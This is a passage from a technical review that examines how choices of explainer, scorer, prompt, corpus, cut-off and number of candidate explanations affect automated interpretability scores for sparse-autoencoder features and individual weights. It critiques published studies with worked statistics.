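GPT-4o mini tended to write longer descriptions, so the researchers also limited both explainers to ten words. The limit lowered both explainers' simulation scores on Apertus-8B but had little effect on Pythia-160M.

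Detection scores were fairly consistent between explainers, with an ICC of 0.747 on Pythia-160M and 0.846 on Apertus-8B. But judging by the lifts, the explainers' top-ten lists shared only one feature on Pythia-160M and three on Apertus-8B. Tied scores are probably one reason, because the standard deviation in this experiment was only about 0.05, which is one step on the detection scale. A pipeline with a good ICC can therefore still be unsuitable for picking the ten best features.

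The experiment also can't show how much of the disagreement comes from using different explainers, because neither explainer wrote a second description from the same passages. Two descriptions by Gemini Flash might also have differed.

Paraphrasing changed the results least, except for fuzzing. On Pythia-160M, the lifts correspond to nine shared features out of ten for detection and purity, seven for simulation and three for fuzzing. These numbers could overstate the robustness to paraphrasing, because the scorer also wrote the paraphrases.

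Van der Ben and colleagues checked this with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini and reported that every score's rankings were more stable with Gemini Flash's paraphrases. However, they appear to compare Gemini Flash's results on Apertus-8B with GPT-4o mini's on Pythia-160M. When both are tested on Pythia-160M, the overlap with GPT-4o mini's paraphrases is lower for detection (eight), purity (seven) and simulation (five), but higher for fuzzing (five). The original test may therefore have somewhat overstated stability for three of the four scores.

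Fuzzing had low ICCs throughout. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. In the draw and explainer experiments, the standard deviation across features was only about 0.04 to 0.06, which by itself lowers the ICC.

The small spread is only part of the explanation. In the paraphrase experiment on Pythia-160M, the standard deviation of fuzzing scores was about 0.09 to 0.11, almost the same as for detection. But with GPT-4o mini's paraphrases, the ICC was 0.328 for fuzzing and 0.868 for detection, so fuzzing scores were also noisier. The confidence interval for the fuzzing ICC runs from −0.164 to 0.679, so its value is very uncertain.

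The detection averages, mostly between 0.60 and 0.70, are also quite low for a test that compares a feature's strongest passages with random text. The prompt may have contributed. The scorer's task is to identify which passages have the feature, but the prompt also includes an instruction that belongs to fuzzing, which is to answer 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled".

### Why averages and similar descriptions hide the problem

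The average score can stay the same while the ranking of features changes, so a stable average doesn't show that individual scores are stable. If two features score 0.9 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5 and 0.9 in the next, the average is 0.7 both times, but the order is reversed. For detection on Apertus-8B, the average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, while the overlap between top-ten lists was 0.99 times the chance level.

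Comparing descriptions doesn't reveal the problem either. These are the average cosine similarities between descriptions of the same feature:

| Choice varied | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Draw | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |

If similar descriptions meant stable scores, changing the draw should do less damage than changing the explainer. For simulation, it did far more.

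The researchers measured similarity with E5-small-v2, an embedding model that gives high scores to almost any pair of sentences. According to its Hugging Face model card, *E5-small-v2*, its cosine similarities usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because of its training, and only their order matters. Two descriptions with little in common could therefore score 0.84.

BERTScore, the study's other similarity measure, has a similar weakness. With RoBERTa models, which the study used, it gives good and bad matches very similar scores, according to the release notes on PyUp, a package-tracking site. Its developers added an optional rescaling to make the scores easier to read.

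Description similarity measures only the explainer's output, so rescaling would not solve the main problem. Noise can also enter later, when the pipeline selects passages for scoring. This happened with the feature in the previous section whose five descriptions were almost identical.

Descriptions can also change with the text samples while scores stay similar. The explainer described one Apertus-8B feature as headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on source code. The feature's simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82. Van der Ben and colleagues present this as an example of stability, but the four descriptions are unrelated, so the explanation is hardly stable. Each description was tested on the corpus it came from, so the scores don't measure whether it would work on the others. Testing every description on all four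 corpora would show this.

Averages and description similarity cannot replace repeated scoring, so the researchers propose a stability check based on ICC and lift, along with a reporting checklist.

### Pipeline choices compared with architecture

The study's main claim rests on a variance decomposition. The appendix gives these shares, as percentages:

| Score and model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
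|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia-160M | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus-8B | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus-8B | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity, Pythia-160M | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity, Apertus-8B | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

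The study also gives a somewhat different set of figures, in which draws account for 59% and architecture for under 7% for simulation on Pythia-160M. For detection on Apertus-8B, the corpus accounts for 50% and architecture for 11%. In both sets of figures, the pipeline accounts for far more than architecture.

The decomposition attributes 38% of the variance to the corpus and 2% to architecture, but the average scores do not show such a large gap. On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across corpora and from 0.602 to 0.756 across architectures, a slightly wider range.

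The likely reason is that the experiments measure different things. The corpus experiment follows the same features across corpora, so it can detect individual features rising and falling even when the average barely changes. The architecture experiment can only compare groups of features. The shares seem to count changes in individual features for pipeline choices but only differences in averages for architecture. If so, they overstate the effect of pipeline choices relative to architecture.

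Changes in how features rank matter to someone choosing individual features to study, while shifts in the average score matter to someone comparing two SAEs. For simulation on Pythia-160M, architecture shifted the average about as much as the corpus did, and much more than the explainer or the paraphrases. Only the draws shifted it more, but their averages are suspect.

The ranking of SAE architectures by average simulation score differed between models, so the experiments don't show that one architecture is better. The standard SAE scored highest on Pythia-160M and Matryoshka lowest, but on Apertus-8B Matryoshka scored highest and BatchTopK lowest.

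Some of these gaps may not come from the architectures. On Apertus-8B, BatchTopK averaged 0.700 for detection and Matryoshka 0.619, a Cohen's d of about 0.7 if the groups were of equal size. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus, explainer and scorer. That difference is as large as the one between the two architectures, and it may come from which features each experiment included, since they sampled features separately.

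This supports the researchers' broader warning about comparing scores across papers, even if their variance shares exaggerate the problem. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises the related objection that explain-and-score methods make it hard to separate the effects of the pipeline from how interpretable the features are.

The study also used only one scorer and one layer per model, so it did not test how the results vary with either. A different scorer might be less sensitive to the order of passages or better at recognising incorrect marks in fuzzing, which would change the shares. Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for all scorers, layers or SAE architectures.

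## Choosing the explainer, the scorer and their prompts

Replacing a weak explainer or scorer with a strong one usually raises scores, while swapping one strong model for another barely changes the average. A new model or prompt may shift every feature's score by a similar amount, which invalidates comparisons between papers but leaves the same features scoring highest. It may also reorder the features, which changes the conclusions of a single study even if the average stays the same. When the explainer and scorer are the same model or come from the same family, their shared biases can raise scores without making the descriptions more accurate.

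### Model size

The most detailed measurements use models from 2024. Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9b, scoring each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. By default, they used Llama 3.1 70b, compressed to four bits per weight, as both explainer and scorer. The table shows the median scores when they changed the model in one of these two roles. Simulation scores and human descriptions cover only 100 features.

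| Role | Model | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | Llama 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Explainer | Llama 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Explainer | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Scorer | Llama 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Scorer | Llama 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

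Switching from Llama 70b to Llama 8b, as either explainer or scorer, lowers the fuzzing median by 0.06 and the detection median by 0.04. Random descriptions score 0.51 on both tests, so the drop in fuzzing is about a quarter of the margin above chance. Because the drop is the same in either role, you can't tell from a low score whether the description is bad or the scorer failed to apply a good one.

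With Claude as the scorer, the median score is lower for detection and higher for simulation than with Llama 70b. Claude's detection scores are also more spread out, with the middle half between 0.58 and 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for Llama 70b. Subtracting the difference in medians would therefore not make the two scorers' scores match.

Claude did no better than Llama 70b as an explainer, but Paulo and colleagues had not optimised their prompt for Claude and say it might have done better if they had. Comparing explainers with one fixed prompt partly measures how well the prompt suits each model, so the plateau above 70b may not hold for newer explainers.

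Puri and colleagues found a similar pattern with six explainers. Average purity was 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.70 for both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, and 0.73 for GPT-4o. The 1B model often failed to follow the required output format, which may partly explain its low score.

### Examples and instructions

Paulo and colleagues also varied what the explainer receives. Besides fuzzing and detection, they report an embedding score, which measures how well an embedding model picks out the activating passages by their similarity to the description.

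| Change to the explainer's input | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random examples from the whole activation range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
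| No activation values in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Activation values in the prompt | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The spread of the fuzzing scores suggests that each median has a standard error of a little under 0.01. The gain from 10 to 40 examples is probably real, but the small drop from 40 to 60 could be due to chance.

The best way to select examples depends on the score. Showing the explainer only the strongest examples gives the worst fuzzing and detection scores but the best embedding score. The low fuzzing and detection scores make sense because the test passages come from the whole activation range, and descriptions based only on the strongest passages tend to be too narrow. A test that used only the strongest passages would not reveal this weakness.

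For single features, the choice between strongest and random examples can affect the score far more than the medians suggest. One feature is active on "buffer", "buff" and the name "Buffy". The explainer described only the idea of a buffer when it was shown the strongest examples, and the detection score was 0.74. When it was shown random examples, it included the other words and scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a description about food, which scored 0.89, while random examples led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

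Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the explainer to write out its reasoning before the description, did not help. Researchers at EleutherAI reported in their July 2024 post that it made Llama 3 70b focus on irrelevant details and write vague descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that it changed the fuzzing and detection scores little and took much longer, so they left it out of their main experiments. Many newer models reason before they answer by default, so choosing one may also mean choosing this setting.

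Puri and colleagues found somewhat larger effects of the prompt on clarity, another of their scores. To measure clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the pipeline checks whether they activate the feature more than ordinary passages do. The score is |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. These are the results for a 16,000-feature SAE of Gemma 2 2b:

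| Change to the explainer's prompt | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| From no worked examples to 20 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| From 5 activating passages to 50 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| From marked tokens to a list of tokens with their activations | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.69 to 0.72 |

Twenty worked examples raised the cost of describing 1,000 features from $2.13 to $5.09. The token-list result contradicts earlier research, which found marked tokens better.

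Together, several small changes can reverse a comparison. Puri and colleagues tuned their own prompt and text preparation, then compared their descriptions with existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. They did this for the 16,000-feature SAE and for a 65,000-feature SAE of the same model:

| Descriptions | SAE | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.69 |
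| Tuned prompt | 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The smaller SAE scores higher within each pipeline. But comparing the small SAE's scores from Neuronpedia with the large SAE's from the tuned pipeline would make the large one look better. The tuned prompt also had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same evaluation framework to improve it.

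Individual instructions can make certain mistakes more likely. Puri and colleagues tell the explainer to focus on the marked tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". For the "stop" feature, this could lead the explainer to give the over-broad description "the word stop".

The scorer's prompt needs checking too. The detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues contains the same stray instruction about mislabeled tokens as the one used by van der Ben and colleagues. Llama 70b still reached a median of 0.74 with this prompt, so the instruction doesn't rule out reasonable scores. The prompt also includes a confusing worked example. Its description is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", but the example's answer accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard and rejects one about a defensive end. The real feature may behave that way,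 but the scorer can't infer this from the description.

### Changes in ranking

A tester can check whether a new scorer changes how features rank by giving the old and new scorers the same descriptions and passages. EleutherAI's researchers found that scores from models of different sizes were correlated, and suggested fitting a calibration curve to convert one model's scores into another's. A rising curve can correct a general shift in scores, but not differences in how the models rank the features.

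*C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, repeats the test with newer scorers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 scored 128 features from each SAE, and their scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. The paper concludes that the rankings are consistent, but this is too strong for someone choosing individual features. If the scores were normally distributed, the two scorers' top tenths would share only about 57% of their features at a correlation of 0.81, and about 76% at 0.94. The two explainers that van der Ben and colleagues compared likewise had fairly consistent detection scores but different top-ten lists. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 are also both OpenAI models, so comparing them can't reveal a bias they share.

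Even a small disagreement rate can matter if most passages don't express the concept. Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o rate about 288,000 passages, of which it rated 243,233 as not expressing the concept, 24,766 as partly expressing it and 19,716 as clearly expressing it. They then measured how often other models gave the same rating:

| Scorer | Absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
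| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

GPT-4o mini disagreed with 6.6% of GPT-4o's "absent" ratings. That is about 16,000 passages, almost as many as GPT-4o rated "clearly present". Purity excludes the ones GPT-4o mini rated "partly present", but the ones it rated "clearly present" can change the score a lot. Some of the disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes, since its ratings are only a reference.

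A newer model can achieve a better score without making better use of the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 small features. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the most strongly activating token was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language model scorers. A scorer that picked up on this pattern could improve its score on any description, good or bad.

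### Using one model for both roles

Many pipelines use the same model as explainer and scorer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs in which one model writes the description and then predicts which new passages will activate the feature. SAEBench checks these predictions against recorded activations, so the model can't raise the score just by favouring its own style. But it may interpret its own vague wording differently from another model or a person. If it writes "formal transitions" to describe words like "however" and "therefore", it may later look for those words, while another scorer looks for changes of topic.

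The risk is greater without a prediction test. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o sees the passages that activate a feature most strongly and, in one response, describes the feature, classifies what triggers it and scores its interpretability. It could give a high score to a plausible description that fails on new text. The paper compares GPT-4o's annotations with human annotations, which helps, but people who see only those passages could make the same mistake.

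*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids using one model for both roles. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each write descriptions and score the other's, using separate sets of articles for the two steps. This prevents self-scoring but doesn't measure how much difference it would have made. For that, a tester needs all four combinations, as in this invented example:

| Explainer | Qwen as scorer | Mistral as scorer |
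|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Pairs that use the same model as explainer and scorer average 0.79, which is 0.06 higher than the 0.73 average for mixed pairs. A tester who ran only the mixed pairs would see 0.74 and 0.72 and couldn't tell whether Qwen writes better explanations or Mistral gives higher scores.

Some published explainer comparisons may contain this kind of bias. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their scorer, and the two explainers with the highest clarity were GPT-4o (0.61) and GPT-4o mini (0.58), ahead of Llama 3.3 70B (0.54). GPT-4o mini and Llama tied on purity. The OpenAI models may write better descriptions, or GPT-4o mini may be better at writing test passages from descriptions in a familiar style.

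Training an explainer on a score can create a similar problem. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions from a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores. The top tenth of features by simulation score had slightly better clarity than the full sample but worse purity, so the score used to train the explainer did not select features that responded only to the described concept.

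Agreement with human judgments also needs careful interpretation. In *C²R*, GPT-5 mini agreed with people 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74, which could happen if most answers were "no". *From Input to Output* checks its scores with more than one model, and two researchers also review a sample of 40 features.

### Identical settings, different output

At temperature zero, a language model always chooses the highest-scoring token, a procedure called greedy decoding. This removes random sampling, but rounding can still cause the same prompt to produce different text.

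Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a language model the differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that choice.

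The order of additions can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Horace He and collaborators explained this in "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), they argue that the programs doing the arithmetic can give identical results for batches of the same size but add numbers in a different order when the size changes. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that batch sizes vary with server load, which the user can't control. A fixed random seed doesn't help because it controls sampling, not the order of additions.

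*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect of batch size on Qwen3-8B's output for one prompt. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the single-prompt run starting at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the single-prompt run. One prompt can't show how often batching changes the output, but this example shows that larger batches don't necessarily change it more.

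Short outputs give the problem fewer chances to occur. In EleutherAI's pipeline, descriptions averaged about 30 tokens and scorer responses 12, while an explainer that writes out its reasoning may produce hundreds. Paulo and colleagues' scorer judges five passages at once and returns a list of answers, so a change in the first answer may influence the other four. Using the scorer's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers should make the score less sensitive, because a shift in probability from 0.501 to 0.499 is tiny but reverses the answer.

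Researchers who run their own models can prevent the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang server that keeps the order of additions fixed regardless of batch size. It slows the model by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines post. Exact repetition makes errors easier to trace, but resolving a near-tie the same way each time doesn't make it any more meaningful.

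A company can change a hosted model without changing its name or telling users. If a researcher scores one SAE before the change and another after it, any resulting shift in scores will look like a difference between the SAEs. Scoring features from both SAEs in mixed order reduces this risk. Researchers can also rescore a fixed set of descriptions and passages in every session to detect changes.

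Puri and colleagues name a dated version, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which is more precise than "GPT-4o mini" but only helps others repeat the work while OpenAI still offers that version. After OpenAI retires it, others can reanalyse saved outputs or score the old descriptions with a new model, but they can't generate new descriptions with the old explainer. Researchers who use open models can avoid this problem by saving the exact model files. They also need to record how the model was compressed, since the four-bit Llama 70b that Paulo and colleagues used may not give the same answers as the full version.

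### Wrong conclusions in text annotation

Evidence on how often these choices lead to wrong conclusions comes from a related task, labeling texts for social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks, such as identifying the political position of a sentence. They used at least five prompts per task and always set the temperature to zero. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

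They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not (a false positive), showed none where the human labels did (a false negative), or showed one in the opposite direction (a reversal). They defined risk as (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + reversal rate)/2, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the rates were 0.263, 0.317 and 0.043, for a risk of 0.31. The risk was 0.32 for Llama 70B, 0.37 for Llama 8B and 0.50 for Llama 1B, which was hardly better than random labels at 0.53.

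These percentages do not apply directly to interpretability. Deciding whether a passage expresses a concept is very similar to text annotation, but explain-and-score pipelines combine many such decisions into a score, and detection scoring checks the decisions against recorded activations. The closest parallel in interpretability is a study that tests whether one SAE's features score significantly higher than another's.

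Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some labels reached a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93%, yet the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50%. A few errors can lead to a wrong conclusion if they occur more often in one group than the other. The same could happen in an SAE comparison if, for example, the scorer has more trouble with source code features and one SAE has more of them.

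Baumann and colleagues also found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even among the seven best models, the false-positive figure was 69.7%. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only one could therefore support almost any conclusion.

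In a regression analysis, a prompt's level of detail and its use of worked examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. But the regression explained only 15% of the total variation, and it treated label accuracy as a separate factor, which may have absorbed some of the prompt's effect. It also did not isolate the effect of paraphrasing. Results near the significance threshold were much less reliable, with the false-positive rate approaching 70% when the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05.

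## Setting thresholds and the number of candidate explanations

Interpretability pipelines contain many cut-offs besides significance thresholds. When researchers report that "30% of features are interpretable", they mean that 30% scored above a cut-off they chose. Many pipelines also generate several candidate explanations for each feature and keep the one with the highest score, which lifts more features over the cut-off. The cut-off and the number of candidates can both change the reported percentage a lot. They are less likely to change which of two models ranks higher, but they can.

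### From scores to percentages

Suppose feature scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Then 50% of the features pass a cut-off of 0.70, 31% pass 0.75 and 16% pass 0.80. All three cut-offs sound reasonable, but about three times as many features pass the lowest as pass the highest.

Small shifts in the scores have a similar effect. Paulo and colleagues' median detection score fell by 0.04 when they used Llama 8b instead of Llama 70b. If every score in the example fell by 0.04, the pass rate at 0.75 would drop from 31% to 18%.

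Noise that averages zero also changes the pass rate. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 increases the standard deviation of the scores to 0.14, which raises the share of features that pass at 0.80 from 16% to 24%. Whenever the cut-off is above the mean, a noisier test makes the features look more interpretable.

The cut-off can also decide a comparison if the two sets of scores have different spreads:

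| Cut-off | Set A: mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.10 | Set B: mean 0.72, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 5% |

Set B has the higher pass rate at the lowest cut-off and the lower pass rate at the other two. Researchers can check for such reversals by plotting each set's pass rate against the cut-off. If the curves cross, which set does better depends on how good an explanation has to be to pass.

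### Keeping the best of several candidates

A language model can write a different description each time, so it makes sense to ask for several and keep the best. But the best score is partly luck. Suppose N candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. According to Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the highest score will on average exceed the mean by about:

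s × (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This is 1.54s for 10 candidates and 2.50s for 100.

Keeping the best-scoring of several candidate explanations can greatly raise the pass rate, even when none of the explanations is any better. If every candidate has a true score of 0.60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, a single candidate has a 0.6% chance of reaching a threshold of 0.75. The best of 10 has a 6% chance, and the best of 100 has a 46% chance.

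Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true differences between candidates are as large as the noise, about half of the lead is luck. Scoring the winner again on fresh examples removes the luck, because the new noise had no influence on the choice. Rescoring all the candidates and picking the best again would bring the problem back.

The formula probably overstates the inflation in most pipelines. Candidate explanations for the same feature are often near-copies and are scored on the same test passages, so their scores are correlated. Chance therefore inflates the best score among a hundred such candidates less than it would among a hundred independent ones.

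### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much their results depend on both choices. They explain weights, the individual numbers that a network learns in training, rather than features. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces nearly all of its weights to zero, and they wanted to know whether the remaining ones are easier to explain than those of an ordinary, dense model. They studied a sparse model of Python code, two models of simple stories (one sparse and one dense, with the same architecture), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model of general text.

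The pipeline sets each weight to zero in turn and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. It then shows these tokens in context to a language model, which writes short Python functions that return "true" where the weight should matter. For example, one function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a function, the pipeline measures the model's average prediction error, or loss, in four conditions. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L₁ is the loss when the weight works only where the function returns "true", and L₂ is the loss when it works only where the function returns "false". Then:

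recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L₀)/(L − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

If the four losses are 2.00, 2.10, 2.02 and 2.07, recovery is 0.8, inverse is 0.3 and the score is 0.7. This weight would fail at the study's cut-off of 0.75 but pass at 0.70. A function that always returned "true" would have perfect recovery, so the pipeline rejects any function that returns "true" for more than half of the tokens. A function that picks tokens at random gets a score about equal to the share it picks, so this limit keeps its score to about 0.5 or less.

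The pipeline generates 100 candidate functions per weight by default and keeps the best, so it needs fresh text for the final score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut their text into 12 slices, and the pipeline writes and selects functions using only the first. They then rescore each winner on a second slice, and on ten more for a stricter "robust" rate. To count as robust, a weight needs an average score of at least 0.75 over the ten slices, and the score must also be reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. These are the percentages of non-zero weights that pass:

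| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust, ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse code model loses only a twentieth of its passing weights when tested on new text, while Pythia-70m loses more than half. Pythia's scores are also much noisier. Only 47% of the variation between its weights' scores persists when the text changes, compared with about 85–90% for the sparse models. With a cut-off far above the typical score, this noise inflates Pythia's pass rate.

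The code model's largest drop is in the last column, but the reason is unclear. The robust test is stricter, but it may also cover different weights, since the published standard errors are consistent with a sample of about 150 weights for the first two columns and about 440 for the last. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

The gap between sparse and dense models widens under the stricter tests, as the researchers say, but only as a ratio. The sparse story model passes 1.6 times as many weights as the dense one in the first column and 6.4 times as many in the last, while the difference in percentage points stays almost the same, at 8.2, 8.2 and 8.1.

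### What changes and what holds

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the analysis with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 and 150 candidates per weight. The pass rates rose with the number of candidates and levelled off by about 100 for the sparse models, while the dense models' rates stayed low. The four models kept the same order throughout.

Pure noise would produce a similar levelling off, so the curve does not show that 100 candidates are enough to find the right explanation. The formula above gives a rise in the best score of about 0.96s from 10 candidates to 100, but only 0.14s from 100 to 150. The researchers also tested nothing between 20 and 100, so the rates may have levelled off earlier, at a number of candidates that takes much less compute.

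The paper does not state whether these rates were measured on new text. If they were measured on the text used to select the explanations, some of the rise is luck. Plotting the rates on that text and on new text against the number of candidates would show how much, since luck raises only the rate on the text used for selection.

Changing the language model that writes the functions had a larger effect. The default is Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same weights. Stronger language models gave higher pass rates, with differences of up to about 30 percentage points at the 0.75 cut-off. This gap is almost as large as the highest rate in the table. The four studied models still ranked in the same order with every language model and at every cut-off tested.

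A comparison between models can be robust even when the absolute rates are not, because a better writer finds better functions for all four models and their rates tend to rise together. The study gives good evidence that its pipeline explains more weights in the sparse models than in the dense ones, but it can't show whether the true share in the sparse code model is 15% or 35%.

The stable order is also limited as evidence. The code model, the story models and Pythia-70m were trained on different kinds of text, so only the two story models give a clean comparison of sparse with dense. In every setting, the functions can test only for particular tokens or their neighbours, and not, for example, for whether a phrase refers to a person. If dense models have more weights that respond to meaning, they will score lower whichever language model writes the functions.

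This restriction can greatly affect scores. For example, one weight in the code model helps determine when to close a quotation, which depends on whether one is already open. The best score was −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

The percentage also depends on which weights the researchers count. The robust rate for the sparse models is roughly a quarter among weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001. Removing other weights changes the loss so little that dividing by L − L₀ turns tiny numerical errors into large changes in score. The researchers note that weights of exactly zero are trivially interpretable because they do nothing. About 99% of the code model's weights are zero, so counting them would bring its rate to about 99% even if no other weight had an explanation.

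### Cut-offs for finding features

Some pipelines use cut-offs earlier, to decide which features to explain. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which searches for features related to a topic before a second agent refines their explanations. For example, InterpAgent looks for features related to Spanish by running prompts in several languages through the model and checking which features are more active on the Spanish ones.

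A feature passes only if its adjusted p-value is below 0.001, its ranking score is above 2.0, its log-fold change (the logarithm of the ratio between its activity in the two groups) is above 0.5, and its Cohen's d is above 0.3.

A minimum d of 0.3 is a lenient filter for differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter. If activations were normally distributed, a feature with a d of 0.3 would be more active on a random Spanish prompt than on a random non-Spanish prompt only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless feature.

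Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a sensitivity analysis with 18 settings, but it leaves all four cut-offs unchanged. It varies how the system groups similar prompts:

| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Numbers kept per prompt after compressing its activations | 50, 200 |
| Nearest neighbours linked to each prompt | 10, 15, 25 |
| Resolution, which controls how finely the system divides the prompts | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 |

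The test used 200 prompts in each of 17 languages and measured how well the groups matched the languages. The settings scored between 0.016 and 0.031 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match, and between 0.151 and 0.175 on normalized mutual information, another measure of agreement. The quality is consistently poor, although the researchers describe it as robust. The system made 185 to 396 groups, but the large number of groups doesn't explain the low scores, because even 396 groups would have a normalized mutual information of at least 0.64 if each contained only one language.

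In a larger test with 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, the adjusted Rand index was 0.315, about ten times as high as in the smaller test. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data. If they are right, the number of prompts matters far more than any of the settings they varied.

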